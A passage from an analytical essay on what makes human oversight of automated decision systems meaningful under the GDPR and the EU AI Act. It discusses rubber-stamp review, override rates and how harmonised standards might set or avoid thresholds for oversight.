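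The authority found no human involvement at all, so the fine does little to clarify where meaningful involvement begins. It is more informative about timing because it also covers temporary blocks. A driver whose account is blocked on Monday earns nothing until someone reviews the case, so even a careful review on Friday comes after some of the harm is done.

### Making a decision and correcting one

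A recruiter in the loop has to approve each rejection before it goes out, while one on the loop can only stop rejections that the tool sends automatically. Their screens might look almost the same, but when the recruiter is away, no rejections go out in the first case and all of them do in the second.

Baum and Laux distinguish constitutive from corrective involvement. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and they compare her to a gate. It is corrective if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them, and here they compare her to a switch. They use "in the loop" only for constitutive involvement and "on the loop" only for corrective involvement. A well-known scale of automation puts an approval requirement and a veto period on neighbouring levels, which implies that a veto period is only slightly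 more automatic. Baum and Laux object that the person's causal role changes completely between the two levels.

Approving every decision and overseeing a system effectively are separate things, and a person can do either without the other. Suppose a benefits clerk must approve every score and approves 60 of them at eight seconds each. No claimant receives a decision without her, but she catches no errors. Suppose also that a recruiter watches a tool that sends its own rejections. Of the week's 500 rejections, she spots the 25 caused by an unreadable file format and stops them in time. Her oversight is excellent, but nobody considered the other 475 applications. Unless one of the exceptions applies, the employer has probably breached Article 22 in each of those cases, even if all 475 rejections were correct.

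Baum and Laux treat human oversight as always corrective. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Under this definition, a person does not become an overseer just by having to sign every output. They conclude that well-organised oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the mere presence that the wording of Article 22 seems to require. They are right about the wording, but the guidelines and the Amsterdam court already require more than presence, so the difference is smaller in practice.

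Baum and Laux's definition also fits the AI Act imperfectly. It makes the two people who confirm a biometric match under Article 14(5) gates rather than overseers, although the article is titled "Human oversight". AESIA likewise recommends human approval of each output for high-risk uses. Baum and Laux say they do not aim to explain the Act's own terms, so this mismatch does not refute their definition, but a standards committee could not adopt their vocabulary unchanged.

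Often one person has to do both jobs. A clerk who must clear a queue of scores is also best placed to notice when the scores start to drift, but clearing the queue makes it hard to step back and look for drift. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer, like the clinical safety officer in the hospital example, and software that shows the clerk where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

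Long use of a system can also reduce an overseer's distance from it. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who has worked for years with a system that warns of danger in intensive care. She can override its alerts, but it has shaped her idea of what a dangerous case looks like. They call this hybrid intelligence, meaning that she could not have formed the same judgement without the system. Such an overseer may share the system's blind spots even when she reads every file and disagrees with it quite often.

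### Control through reasons

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control that does not require anyone to approve or watch each output. Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. Their second, tracing, is that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and can properly answer for its effects.

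The ranking tool that marks down career breaks fails the tracking condition. The employer wants people who can do the job, and an applicant's two years at home with a child are little evidence of whether they can, yet the break changes their score. An assessor could detect this by changing one fact in an application at a time, as in the tests with planted faults. Whether anyone meets the tracing condition depends on the organisation. If the vendor's engineers understand the model but know nothing about the vacancy, and the recruiter knows the vacancy but not the model, there may be nobody who does.

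This account allows for control even when nobody could intervene in time. A system that disconnects a faulty power line within a fraction of a second could be under meaningful human control if it reacts to the right conditions and an engineer who understands it is responsible for its settings. Because the account doesn't require that anyone be able to intervene, it cannot replace Article 22. A well-designed tool with a responsible manager could satisfy both conditions and still reject an applicant without anyone looking at her case.

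Baum and Laux see the account as a complement to their own, which deliberately leaves out moral responsibility. Whoever applies the account must still take the hardest step, deciding which reasons are relevant. An employer may regard willingness to work nights as a good reason to rank someone higher, while a parent may see that criterion as a way of screening out parents.

### Three reasons for wanting a person

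People want a human involved for different reasons. One is that the human may catch errors. Another is respect for the person judged, who may feel entitled to have somebody listen to her and consider her case. A third is that somebody should answer for the result. The philosopher Linda Eggert discusses problems with meaningful human control of weapons under the similar headings of compliance, dignity and responsibility.

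When a system is almost always right, different reasons for human involvement call for different kinds of review. Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit applications and gets 9,900 right, and a reviewer agrees with it every time. At five minutes each, her reviews take 833 hours, about half a working year, and all 100 errors get through. If the aim was to catch errors, that time was wasted, and the office would do better to have her check a sample for patterns and spend extra time on cases where the system is unsure.

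Suppose a reviewer approves all 10,000 of an AI system's recommendations, 100 of which are wrong. Whether she has shown the applicants respect depends on how she came to agree. She might have read each file and looked for a reason to decide otherwise, but found none because the errors stem from missing records that no file reveals. Another reviewer could produce the same log by clicking without reading, and would not have considered anyone's case.

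The best defence of that consideration, even if it never changes the outcome, is that a defendant whom the evidence clearly convicts still has a claim to a proper trial. This answers the criticism that the consideration is an expensive ritual that leaves applicants no better off, but only if the reviewer would have decided differently had the file been different. A reviewer who would approve anything offers the applicant nothing, however long she spends on the file.

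The careful reviewer can answer for each decision by explaining why it seemed right to her, while the clicking reviewer can only point to the score. Neither chose the system, so the manager who introduced it has more to answer for than either of them. The office would be using the clicking reviewer as a moral crumple zone if it held her responsible for the 100 errors.

The choice of reason also affects the definition of "meaningful". The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By these definitions, the careful reviewer's work is neither meaningful nor effective, because she improved nothing. She passes the test that the AEPD describes, because she had the authority to change each decision and considered all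 the relevant data. The EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation, so a court would probably start from the guidelines. The EDPS's definitions also overlap so much that involvement could hardly be meaningful without being effective.

Checking a sample serves accuracy but not the other two aims. The EDPS warns that people whose cases aren't selected may suffer errors that go unnoticed, with no immediate way to have them corrected. An office could add a hearing for anyone who asks. If 5% of the 10,000 applicants asked and each hearing took 30 minutes, the hearings would take 250 hours, less than a third of the time needed to read every file, and everyone who asked would speak to someone who listens. However, Article 22 allows this model only where one of its exceptions applies, and the model does little for people who don't know that software decided their case or are afraid to complain.

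### Override rates in public systems

Regulators and researchers often look first at how often people override a system. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers judge for themselves.

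For Poland, the EDPS describes the conditions of oversight rather than giving an override rate. From 2014 to 2019, the public employment services used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups by characteristics such as age, education and work history, and the group determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear instructions on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. This is better evidence of token involvement than the Spanish figure, since an adviser whose manager forbids overrides has no authority in the sense of the guidelines, whatever her override rate.

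Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data from 2016 to 2019, shows how managers can make human review ineffective without forbidding anything. Staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices processed.

A low override rate alone is weak evidence of token oversight, just as it is weak evidence of automation bias, because the system may be accurate. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and overseers override 50 outputs, or 5%. If they override exactly the 50 errors, none remain. If they choose at random, they correct two or three errors and overturn about 47 correct answers, which leaves around 95 wrong at the same override rate.

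If the system's error rate is known, the override rate at least sets a limit:

share of outputs left wrong ≥ system's error rate − override rate.

If VioGén's recommendations were wrong in 20% of cases, an override rate of 5% would leave at least 15% of cases wrong. But its error rate is hard to establish. Police protect the women it rates as high risk, so if no violence follows, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

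The number of cases an auditor reviews matters too. Suppose a tool is wrong in one file out of 100, and a recruiter catches half of its errors and never overturns a correct answer. The chance that she overrides nothing in 100 files is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so an auditor could easily find no overrides. In 1,000 files, the chance falls to 0.7%, and finding no overrides would be a strong reason to suspect that she catches far fewer than half of the errors. Laux and Ruschemeier refer to proposals from work on racial and gender bias in American courts to record decisions so that a track record builds up. When errors are this rare, the record has to cover far more than 100 cases before a lack of overrides is strong evidence of poor oversight.

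An auditor who wants to know whether people judge or merely approve could look for several signs.

| Evidence | If the reviewer judges | If she rubber-stamps |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Mostly where the system is wrong | Almost none, or unrelated to its errors |
| Time per file | Longer for difficult files | Short and nearly uniform |
| Documents opened | The file behind the output | Only the output |
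| Planted faults | She catches many of them | She accepts most of them |
| Judgement recorded before she sees the output | She sometimes keeps it against the system | She nearly always drops it |
| Contact with the person judged | Some conversations change the result | None do |

No single sign is conclusive. An experienced reviewer may work quickly because she knows which page matters, and a long review time may only mean that she left the file open while doing something else. Planting faults to see whether reviewers catch them comes closest to a direct test, but as with biometric matches, it is risky in live use.

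In airport security, Threat Image Projection software adds images of fictional threats to X-ray pictures of real bags at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed them. The EDPS presents this as a way to keep operators alert, and the method also measures their performance. It should be safe because the software records which items are fictional and can tell the screener before anyone searches the bag. A benefits office could do the same with invented applicants, provided the invented faults never affected a real claim.

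The EDPS recommends regular external audits that examine how much operators depend on the system, whether they have enough time and information, and whether the organisation's culture encourages them to challenge the system. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to presume that the system decides alone and to organise oversight accordingly. This shifts the burden of proof to the organisation, which can usually name a reviewer and leave others to show that the reviewer does nothing. The Amsterdam court in effect did the same when it expected Uber to show what its risk team had done.

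### Humanwashing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" makes this kind of evidence seem unnecessary. They compare its use to greenwashing because writers and companies use it to present a system favourably without disclosing its drawbacks.

Wilson and colleagues trace the problem with "human in the loop" to the metaphor. Early work on remotely controlled machines involved a real loop, in which sensors fed a controller, the controller moved the machine, and the sensors picked up the new situation. An engineer could add a person to that circuit. A system that decides on loans has no such circuit, because its decisions do not routinely flow back to the sources of its data. In everyday speech, someone who is "in the loop" is merely informed. The phrase can therefore describe both a person who controls the outcome and one who is only told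 about it. They accept the term for systems that learn from human feedback, but point out that such loops exist to improve the model, not to oversee it.

Wilson and colleagues also see a legal incentive to claim that a person takes part. The GDPR's protections for automated decisions apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated. The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. The general right of access to one's data still applies when a decision is only partly automated, so Wilson and colleagues overstate the gap when they write that people keep no GDPR protection. People mainly lose the rights to an explanation of the system's logic and to contest the decision before a human being, which may be the rights that matter most to a rejected applicant.

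Their short critique does not count how many claims of human involvement are empty. They plan to observe people who work with such systems and survey them about how often they override the systems. In the meantime, they advise readers to check whether the person is involved in training the system or in its decisions, what effect she is supposed to have, and whether there is any evidence that she has it.

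Baum and Laux also find the "loop" terms vague, but they want to keep them and define them by cause and effect. This would make a company's claims clearer, but it would not stop humanwashing. The clerk who approves each score in eight seconds is "in the loop" under their definition, and a company could say so in its advertising. To know whether her approval is worth anything, a claimant would need evidence of what it changes.

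## Engineering questions and value judgements

In nearly every clause of an oversight standard, the drafters have to answer engineering questions, which can be settled with tests and technique, and make value judgements about how to weigh one person's interests or rights against another's. For example, an auditor can measure how often an overseer's approval changes a result, but deciding how often it should do so requires a value judgement.

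| Decision | What measurement can settle | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | How long people take to notice, understand and act, and how soon the harm occurs | Which event counts as the harm, such as the rejection email or the lost job |
| Interface functions | Whether override, reversal and stop work in the finished product | How much effort an override may cost, and which functions a low-risk product can omit |
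| Test method | How results change with the participants, the workload and the share of planted errors | Which outputs count as errors, and how much evidence is enough |
| Acceptable rate of missed errors | The shares of errors caught and of correct answers overturned | How bad each kind of mistake is, and for whom |
| Tolerable over-reliance | People's accuracy without the system, with correct advice and with wrong advice | How many people may lose a correct decision so that others gain one |
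| Overseer competence | Whether people with a given profile find planted faults | The minimum score, and who pays for better staff |
| Number of reviewers | How many true and false matches one, two or three people confirm | How many offenders may escape to spare an innocent person |
| Infeasibility of intervention | The time available, people's fastest reaction and the cost of waiting | How much cost or delay a provider must accept before it may call intervention infeasible |

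Interface functions are mostly an engineering matter, since anyone can check whether an override remains in place after the next recalculation. Deciding whether oversight is infeasible requires a value judgement. Suppose a provider finds that having a recruiter approve each question in an interview chat adds 40 seconds, and that a fifth of applicants then give up. The provider can measure both effects, but whether they make approval infeasible or only expensive depends on how much lost business a firm may weigh against an applicant's right not to face an unlawful question.

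Drafters can treat a value judgement as an engineering question, or the reverse. Listing a tolerated miss rate in an annex of technical values makes it look like a finding, although the drafters chose it. Drafters who say that oversight depends too much on context to measure would excuse providers from a test they could easily run.

### An argument against technical thresholds

Much of the criticism of AI standards rests on an argument with two premises:

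1. Standards should supply the technical means to ends that the legislator has set.
2. A threshold for oversight distributes risk between a firm and the people its system affects.
3. Setting such a threshold is therefore not only a technical matter, and a standards committee should not do it alone.

The premise about risk is enough to show that setting thresholds is not only a technical matter. The objection to the committee also needs the premise about the legislator, because somebody could accept that setting thresholds involves weighing interests and still want engineers to do it.

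The cost of review shows how a standard distributes risk between employers and applicants. Suppose the ranking tool wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 applicants and makes no other errors. In invented tests, recruiters catch 60 of these errors when they spend five minutes on each file and 80 when they spend eight. The slower review takes 50 more hours. At 40 euros an hour, it costs the employer 2,000 euros more, or 100 euros for each of the 20 additional applicants it protects. The employer bears this cost if the standard requires recruiters to catch 80% of errors, but if it requires only 60%, those 20 applicants bear the loss. Engineers can calculate the cost, but whether the employer should pay it is a value judgement.

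Some improvements avoid this conflict. If a clearer display lets recruiters catch 80 errors in the same five minutes, applicants gain at little cost to the employer. The premise applies once the provider has made these cheap improvements and further gains require more of the overseer's time.

#### Acceptable risk in other standards

The Commission describes standards as ways to achieve goals that legislators set. *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box* (Goodman, 2023) cites Commission guidance that calls for precise legal requirements so that standards bodies do not have to make political choices, such as setting the maximum exposure to a hazard. EU toy law follows this approach by limiting how much of certain chemicals may pass from a toy to its user, while the standard EN 71-3 supplies the technical solution for staying within the limits.

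Some safety standards for other products set an acceptable level of risk. EN 71-7, for example, limits the preservative climbazole to 0.2% of a finger paint. Tartaro raises this as an objection to his own view in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation*. Another committee could presumably require a system for diagnosing melanoma to miss fewer than 13.6% of cases, the rate of diagnostic error for the disease. Tartaro replies that the paint limit rests on toxicology, where scientists share methods for determining a safe dose. No comparable method shows that 13.6% is the right limit for an AI system, and choosing it assumes that a system is good enough once it performs as well as people.

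The reply shows a difference of degree. Toxicologists can estimate how harm rises with the dose, but someone still has to decide how wide a safety margin children should have. The paint limit is uncontroversial because hardly anyone disputes that decision. Tartaro partly allows for this by attributing the difference to both shared methods and agreement on values. Manufacturers of medical devices must also judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". They cope better because clinical investigations follow an international standard and the profession broadly agrees on the trade-offs.

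A committee could probably agree on a threshold sooner for some systems than for others. Hospitals have long experience of measuring missed diagnoses, so a limit on them is conceivable for a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Tartaro counts recruitment and social benefits among the areas where shared criteria are hard to establish.

Gornet and Maxwell (2024) also object, in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, that a threshold for unfairness would in effect fix how much discrimination the law accepts. This objection applies to oversight whenever the errors an overseer misses are discriminatory rejections. But recruiters will miss some of those rejections whether or not a standard gives a figure, and without a figure the people affected may find it harder to contest how many are missed.

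#### Ends that Parliament has already chosen

A defender of thresholds could argue that legislators have already made the political decisions, since Article 14 states the aim and requires measures "commensurate" with the risks. The committee would only have to work out which measures meet that requirement.

Tartaro answers with a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. A term is vague if its boundary is blurred, as when people disagree about whether 27°C is hot. It is contestable if applying it also requires a value judgement, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether something is "fair". Tartaro argues that "commensurate" is both. A technology firm might consider notifications and later audits commensurate for a system, while a human rights organisation might insist on a person in the loop at all times, and more data about the system would not settle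 their disagreement.

Goodman lists questions that the Commission's 2021 proposal left open, including how much oversight is necessary, how many people it takes, and whether evidence that people oversee systems poorly should affect what counts as sufficient. The final Act leaves most of these questions open. Laux and Ruschemeier also find no specific guidance in the Act on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable.

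Legislators can settle such matters, as they did when they required two reviewers for biometric matches. The objection therefore holds for the decisions that Parliament and the member states made, but they did not decide what rate of missed errors is tolerable.

#### A procedure without a threshold

Drafters could prescribe how to test oversight and let others set the threshold. Gornet and Maxwell recommend this approach for fundamental rights. In their view, a standard can describe a risk management process, collect the known metrics and give companies a common vocabulary. They think it should not determine which definition of fairness suits a particular use, how much unfairness is tolerable or how to trade fairness against performance.

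This takes the largest value judgement away from the committee, but the choice of a metric also favours some people over others. Gornet and Maxwell give an example from NIST, the American standards institute, which has compared ways of scoring face recognition systems for equity. One score compares the groups on which a system performs best and worst, and small changes in the parameters can alter it completely. A score based on the average over all groups is steadier, but a system that fails one group badly and works very well for the others can score the same as one that works acceptably for everyone.

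A test of overseers can hide poor results for one group in the same way. Suppose 90% of the ranking tool's errors concern applicants with unbroken careers, and recruiters catch 85% of those but only 35% of the errors about applicants with a career break. Overall they catch 80%, and a provider that has to report only the average can advertise that figure. Reporting results for the worst-served group separately, as suggested earlier for automation bias, requires little beyond the extra cases needed for a reliable figure.

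#### Voluntary use

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but Gornet and Maxwell consider this true mainly in theory, because a firm that departs from a standard must prove that its product complies. They cite Advocate General Laila Medina, an adviser to the Court of Justice, who called this a commercial risk that no manufacturer would take. The Court held in *James Elliott* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it added that people may need them to check whether a product complies.

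Providers of recruitment systems are probably under less pressure to follow the standard. They assess their own systems with or without one, so no outside body demands proof before the sale, although large customers may write the standard into their contracts. Even if providers were completely free to choose, job applicants would have no say in which standard a provider follows, although they bear part of the risk when the tool wrongly rejects them.

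#### The Commission's check

A harmonised standard takes legal effect only if the Commission cites it, and the Commission can also send a draft back. Gornet and Maxwell conclude from the Court's case law that the Commission is responsible for the political choices in a harmonised standard and the standards bodies for the technical ones. On this reading, a politically accountable institution would be responsible for any threshold. Goodman notes that the Commission frequently uses its power to decline to cite standards, usually on the advice of its consultants.

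Gornet and Maxwell cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who argues that the Commission lacks the staff to examine standards comprehensively. They also point out that neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. Both can object formally, as Ho-Dac (2023) notes in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, but the Commission then decides on the objection.

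Courts have been reluctant to review the value judgements in standards. The EU's tobacco directive relies on ISO standards that measure cigarette emissions with a smoking machine. Dutch health organisations argued that the machine understates emissions by a factor of up to 20 because it leaves open tiny holes in the filter that a smoker's fingers and lips cover. According to Tartaro, the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 on the legal status of references to such standards but did not examine whether the method served the directive's aim of protecting health. A similar dispute could arise over an oversight test in which rested volunteers review 20 files, when real recruiters review 60 a day.

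These objections weaken the argument but do not defeat it. Committees do set acceptable risks in fields where people largely agree on methods and values. Where people do not agree, as in recruitment, somebody accountable to the people at risk should decide what risk is acceptable. The Commission's check meets that condition only if the Commission examines the threshold itself.

### How much evidence is enough

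A committee that sets no threshold must still decide how strong the evidence about oversight has to be, or leave that decision to others. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot make such decisions without value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

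Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 under the name inductive risk, the risk of error in drawing a conclusion from limited evidence. She extended it to earlier steps in research, such as classifying an unclear observation. Tartaro applies the argument to AI providers, who have to judge when their evidence of a system's accuracy is good enough. It applies equally to the evidence on oversight.

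Suppose a standard did require recruiters to catch 80% of a tool's errors. Their true catch rate is 80% with one product and 60% with another, but the assessor sees only the test results. The table shows how often the test gives the wrong verdict if each judgement is independent.

| Test | The 60% product passes | The 80% product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 planted errors, 16 needed to pass | 5% | 37% |
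| 20 planted errors, 14 needed to pass | 25% | 9% |
| 100 planted errors, 71 needed to pass | under 2% | about 1% |

With 20 planted errors, a stricter pass mark protects applicants by admitting fewer bad products, but it also rejects more good ones, which harms providers. If good and bad products are equally common, a pass mark of 16 is better when admitting a bad product does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The factor of 1.4 can be calculated statistically, but the amount of harm each mistake does cannot. Planting 100 errors almost removes the conflict, but at a realistic rate of one error in ten files, the test then takes 1,000 files, or 83 hours at five minutes each. Whoever sets the length of the test weighs the provider's expense against the risk to applicants.

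Douglas's point about unclear observations also applies here. A recruiter in the test might flag a wrong rejection to a colleague without overturning it. If the provider counts this as a catch, the provider's score rises. A standard can set the counting rule in advance, so that the provider does not choose it after seeing the results.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to those who must act. Similarly, a provider could report the share of errors that recruiters caught, with its margin of uncertainty, and let others decide whether that is enough. The provider would still choose which errors to plant and how to count them, but Jeffrey's approach leaves far fewer value judgements with the tester. It resembles what several scholars now propose for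 AI standards.

### Where the positions differ

The Commission and the Joint Research Centre expect the most from standards and call for verifiable criteria. The Act's recitals likewise state that standardisation should play a key role in providing technical solutions. There are good reasons for this, since a small firm cannot design a screen from the word "commensurate" alone, and without common criteria the authorities of 27 countries may interpret the word differently.

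Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this reliance on standards early on, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Gornet and Maxwell cite them as claiming that the real rule-making would take place in standardisation and that the standards bodies lack the expertise to assess fundamental rights. The Commission's later request has two sentences on oversight, which fit the first claim because they leave the committee to work out almost everything.

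Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), describe trade-offs between competing interests and disputed readings of concepts such as fairness as "hard normative questions". They argue that a standards committee lacks the democratic legitimacy to answer these questions itself. If it only records whatever consensus it finds, which they regard as the usual practice, it leaves the hardest questions to developers and users. They propose "ethical disclosure by default", under which standards would require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting. People with the legitimacy to decide in a particular setting would then have the information to do so.

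Goodman's reading of three ISO/IEC documents supports the prediction that committees avoid the hardest questions. A technical report on bias notes that age-based profiling may be unacceptable in hiring but that age can be critical in choosing a medical treatment. For thresholds, it refers readers to the law and to their organisation's strategy and culture. A draft guide on risk management recommends reducing risks to an "acceptable level" without defining it. Goodman fears that firms will fill such gaps with their commercial values. But ISO and IEC rules do not allow requirements in technical reports or guidance, so these documents are weak evidence of what a European committee with a mandate to write requirements would do.

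Goodman proposes developing shared conventions in regulatory sandboxes, like the Spanish one behind AESIA's guideline, so that the conventions are based on actual cases. But applicants and benefit claimants are not automatically included in a sandbox either.

Ho-Dac, who volunteers as an expert on the French standardisation commission for AI, wants standards to take fundamental rights into account. She argues that the Act treats infringements of rights as risks, so standards meant to reduce the risks it covers cannot ignore them. Courts and regulators assess rights case by case, but an engineer needs guidance before the product exists. A standard could help engineers identify which rights a system affects and anticipate the consequences. Ho-Dac concedes that industry dominates the committees and that no parliament debates their texts, but sees this as a reason to reform standardisation.

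On thresholds, she agrees with the sceptics that the law should decide which infringements are acceptable. Gornet and Maxwell welcome standards on rights that stick to methods and good practice. The remaining disagreement is about compliance. Gornet and Maxwell argue that harmonised standards will always tend towards thresholds, because their legal purpose is to show that a product complies. If they are right, a standard that only requires disclosure is hard to reconcile with a presumption of conformity.

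### Who decides what the standard leaves open

Tartaro argues that value judgements the committee leaves open are made during conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a product meets the law. For recruitment, credit and most other Annex III systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so its own staff decide whether the oversight measures are commensurate, knowing what stricter ones would cost. Tartaro expects cautious and permissive providers to apply different criteria and reach different results, and both could formally comply. He adds that some firms may treat a possible fine as a cost of doing business.

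Notified bodies are outside assessors that a national authority has designated. They assess remote biometric identification systems whose providers have not fully applied harmonised standards, as well as products, such as many medical devices, for which sector law already requires outside assessment. They are more independent than the provider's staff, but most are private companies that the provider pays. Gornet and Maxwell note that notified bodies are accredited for technical competence, not for expertise in fundamental rights.

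Notified bodies can also miss what documents do not show. Between 2001 and 2010 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants with substandard silicone, and the notified body TÜV Rheinland certified them. Tartaro points out that TÜV Rheinland relied on paperwork and that the law did not require it to test the implants. The AI Act does not generally require notified bodies to run tests either. An assessor who reads only the provider's file learns how the provider justified its oversight measures, but not whether radiologists notice the errors.

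The deployer sets its own threshold for missed errors through staffing, whatever the provider intended. An employer that doubles the number of files per recruiter accepts more missed errors, usually without stating a figure. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system, and to describe how they will implement human oversight. An ordinary employer that uses a ranking tool normally has no such duty.

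National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market, can demand the provider's documentation and order corrections. Article 82 lets them act against a system that meets the Act's requirements if it still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider may therefore have to improve the human oversight of a system that already conforms. But the authorities can examine only a small share of systems, and authorities in different countries may disagree about which risks are acceptable.

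Gornet and Maxwell want regulators and judges to decide whether a fairness score is acceptable, because courts are used to weighing rights in individual cases. But somebody has to bring a case, and a rejected applicant rarely knows that an overseer missed an error. A judgment also comes after the harm, and other providers may not learn from it what rate of missed errors would have been low enough.

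The Commission can lay down the technical rules itself as "common specifications" under Article 41. It may do so only if no suitable harmonised standard is in place or expected within a reasonable time, and the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that do not comply with the request or "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". A provider that follows common specifications gains the same presumption of conformity as one that follows harmonised standards. A provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

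Representatives of the member states vote on common specifications, so political responsibility for a threshold set this way would be clearer than for one set by a standards committee. The European Parliament would still have little say. The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline on oversight, but there seems to be no common specification on the subject, and the Commission has reason to wait while a draft standard is under way. To set a threshold, the Commission would also need the evidence on error rates that the committee lacks.

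### Three ways to write the clause

DIN's published table of contents does not show how far prEN 18229-3 goes towards setting a threshold. Drafters have three basic options. In an invented example, recruiters who test a ranking tool catch 62% of the planted errors and overturn 5% of the correct answers.

| | Numerical threshold | Required test without a threshold | Duty to justify one's own threshold |
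|---|---|---|---|
| What the clause requires | Overseers catch at least 70% of planted errors | The provider runs the test and publishes the result | The provider sets a minimum, gives its reasons and meets it |
| Who judges what is enough | The committee | Buyers, authorities and courts | The provider at first, then whoever reviews its reasons |
| What assessors can verify | The result and the pass mark | The test and the published figures | The test, the minimum and whether the reasons exist |
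| Result for this tool | It fails | It conforms | It conforms if the provider's minimum is 62% or lower |
| Main weakness | One figure for very different harms | Very poor oversight can conform | A skilful writer can justify almost anything |

A numerical threshold is the easiest to enforce, and it stops the worst products before they are sold. But one threshold can hardly suit both brain scans and applications for a short internship. Providers could also meet it by planting obvious errors, so the standard would have to specify how hard the errors are to spot, as well as limit wrong overrides. Gornet and Maxwell also pass on a warning that a firm could use a fairness threshold to claim that its system is "fair enough" and stop improving it. A threshold for oversight could have the same effect.

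A required test produces useful evidence even without a threshold. A hospital could use the results to compare two products, and a regulator could ask why one performs so much worse. Disclosure works best when the people reading the figures suffer the harm or have to answer for it. A hospital is liable for missed bleeds, but an employer loses little when a hiring tool wrongly rejects one of 500 applicants. If only employers read the figures, the market may reward the fastest tool rather than the one with the best oversight.

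Such a clause also creates a legal difficulty, because a product whose overseers caught 10% of the errors would conform to it as fully as one whose overseers caught 90%. The committee could state in Annex ZA that the standard covers how to test oversight but not whether the result is sufficient under Article 14. Providers would then have a smaller presumption of conformity, and authorities could still object to the product whose overseers caught 10%.

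Requiring providers to justify their own thresholds comes closest to Tartaro's proposal. Because he expects little agreement on substance, he wants to harmonise the procedure, so that providers explain openly how they resolved the difficult choices. An authority could then compare several providers' reasons, and a shared view of acceptable error rates might emerge over time. However, a provider could measure 62%, declare a minimum of 60% and write the reasons afterwards. The standard could require providers to record the minimum, the reasons and the rules for counting errors before the test begins. It could also require them to consult people the system affects, although providers can choose whom to consult and ignore the answers.

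The three options can work together. A provider could run a prescribed test, publish its results by group, and defend a minimum it set beforehand. Sector standards or common specifications could add numbers where there is enough evidence and agreement. A committee might also want a minimum for every sector, for instance that the system does less harm with an overseer than without one. Even that minimum involves a value judgement, because the result depends on how missed errors are weighed against wrong overrides. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, the eager recruiter meets the minimum if a missed error counts five times as much as a wrong override, but fails it if the two count equally. The provider would therefore have to declare its weights, and an authority would have to be free to reject them.
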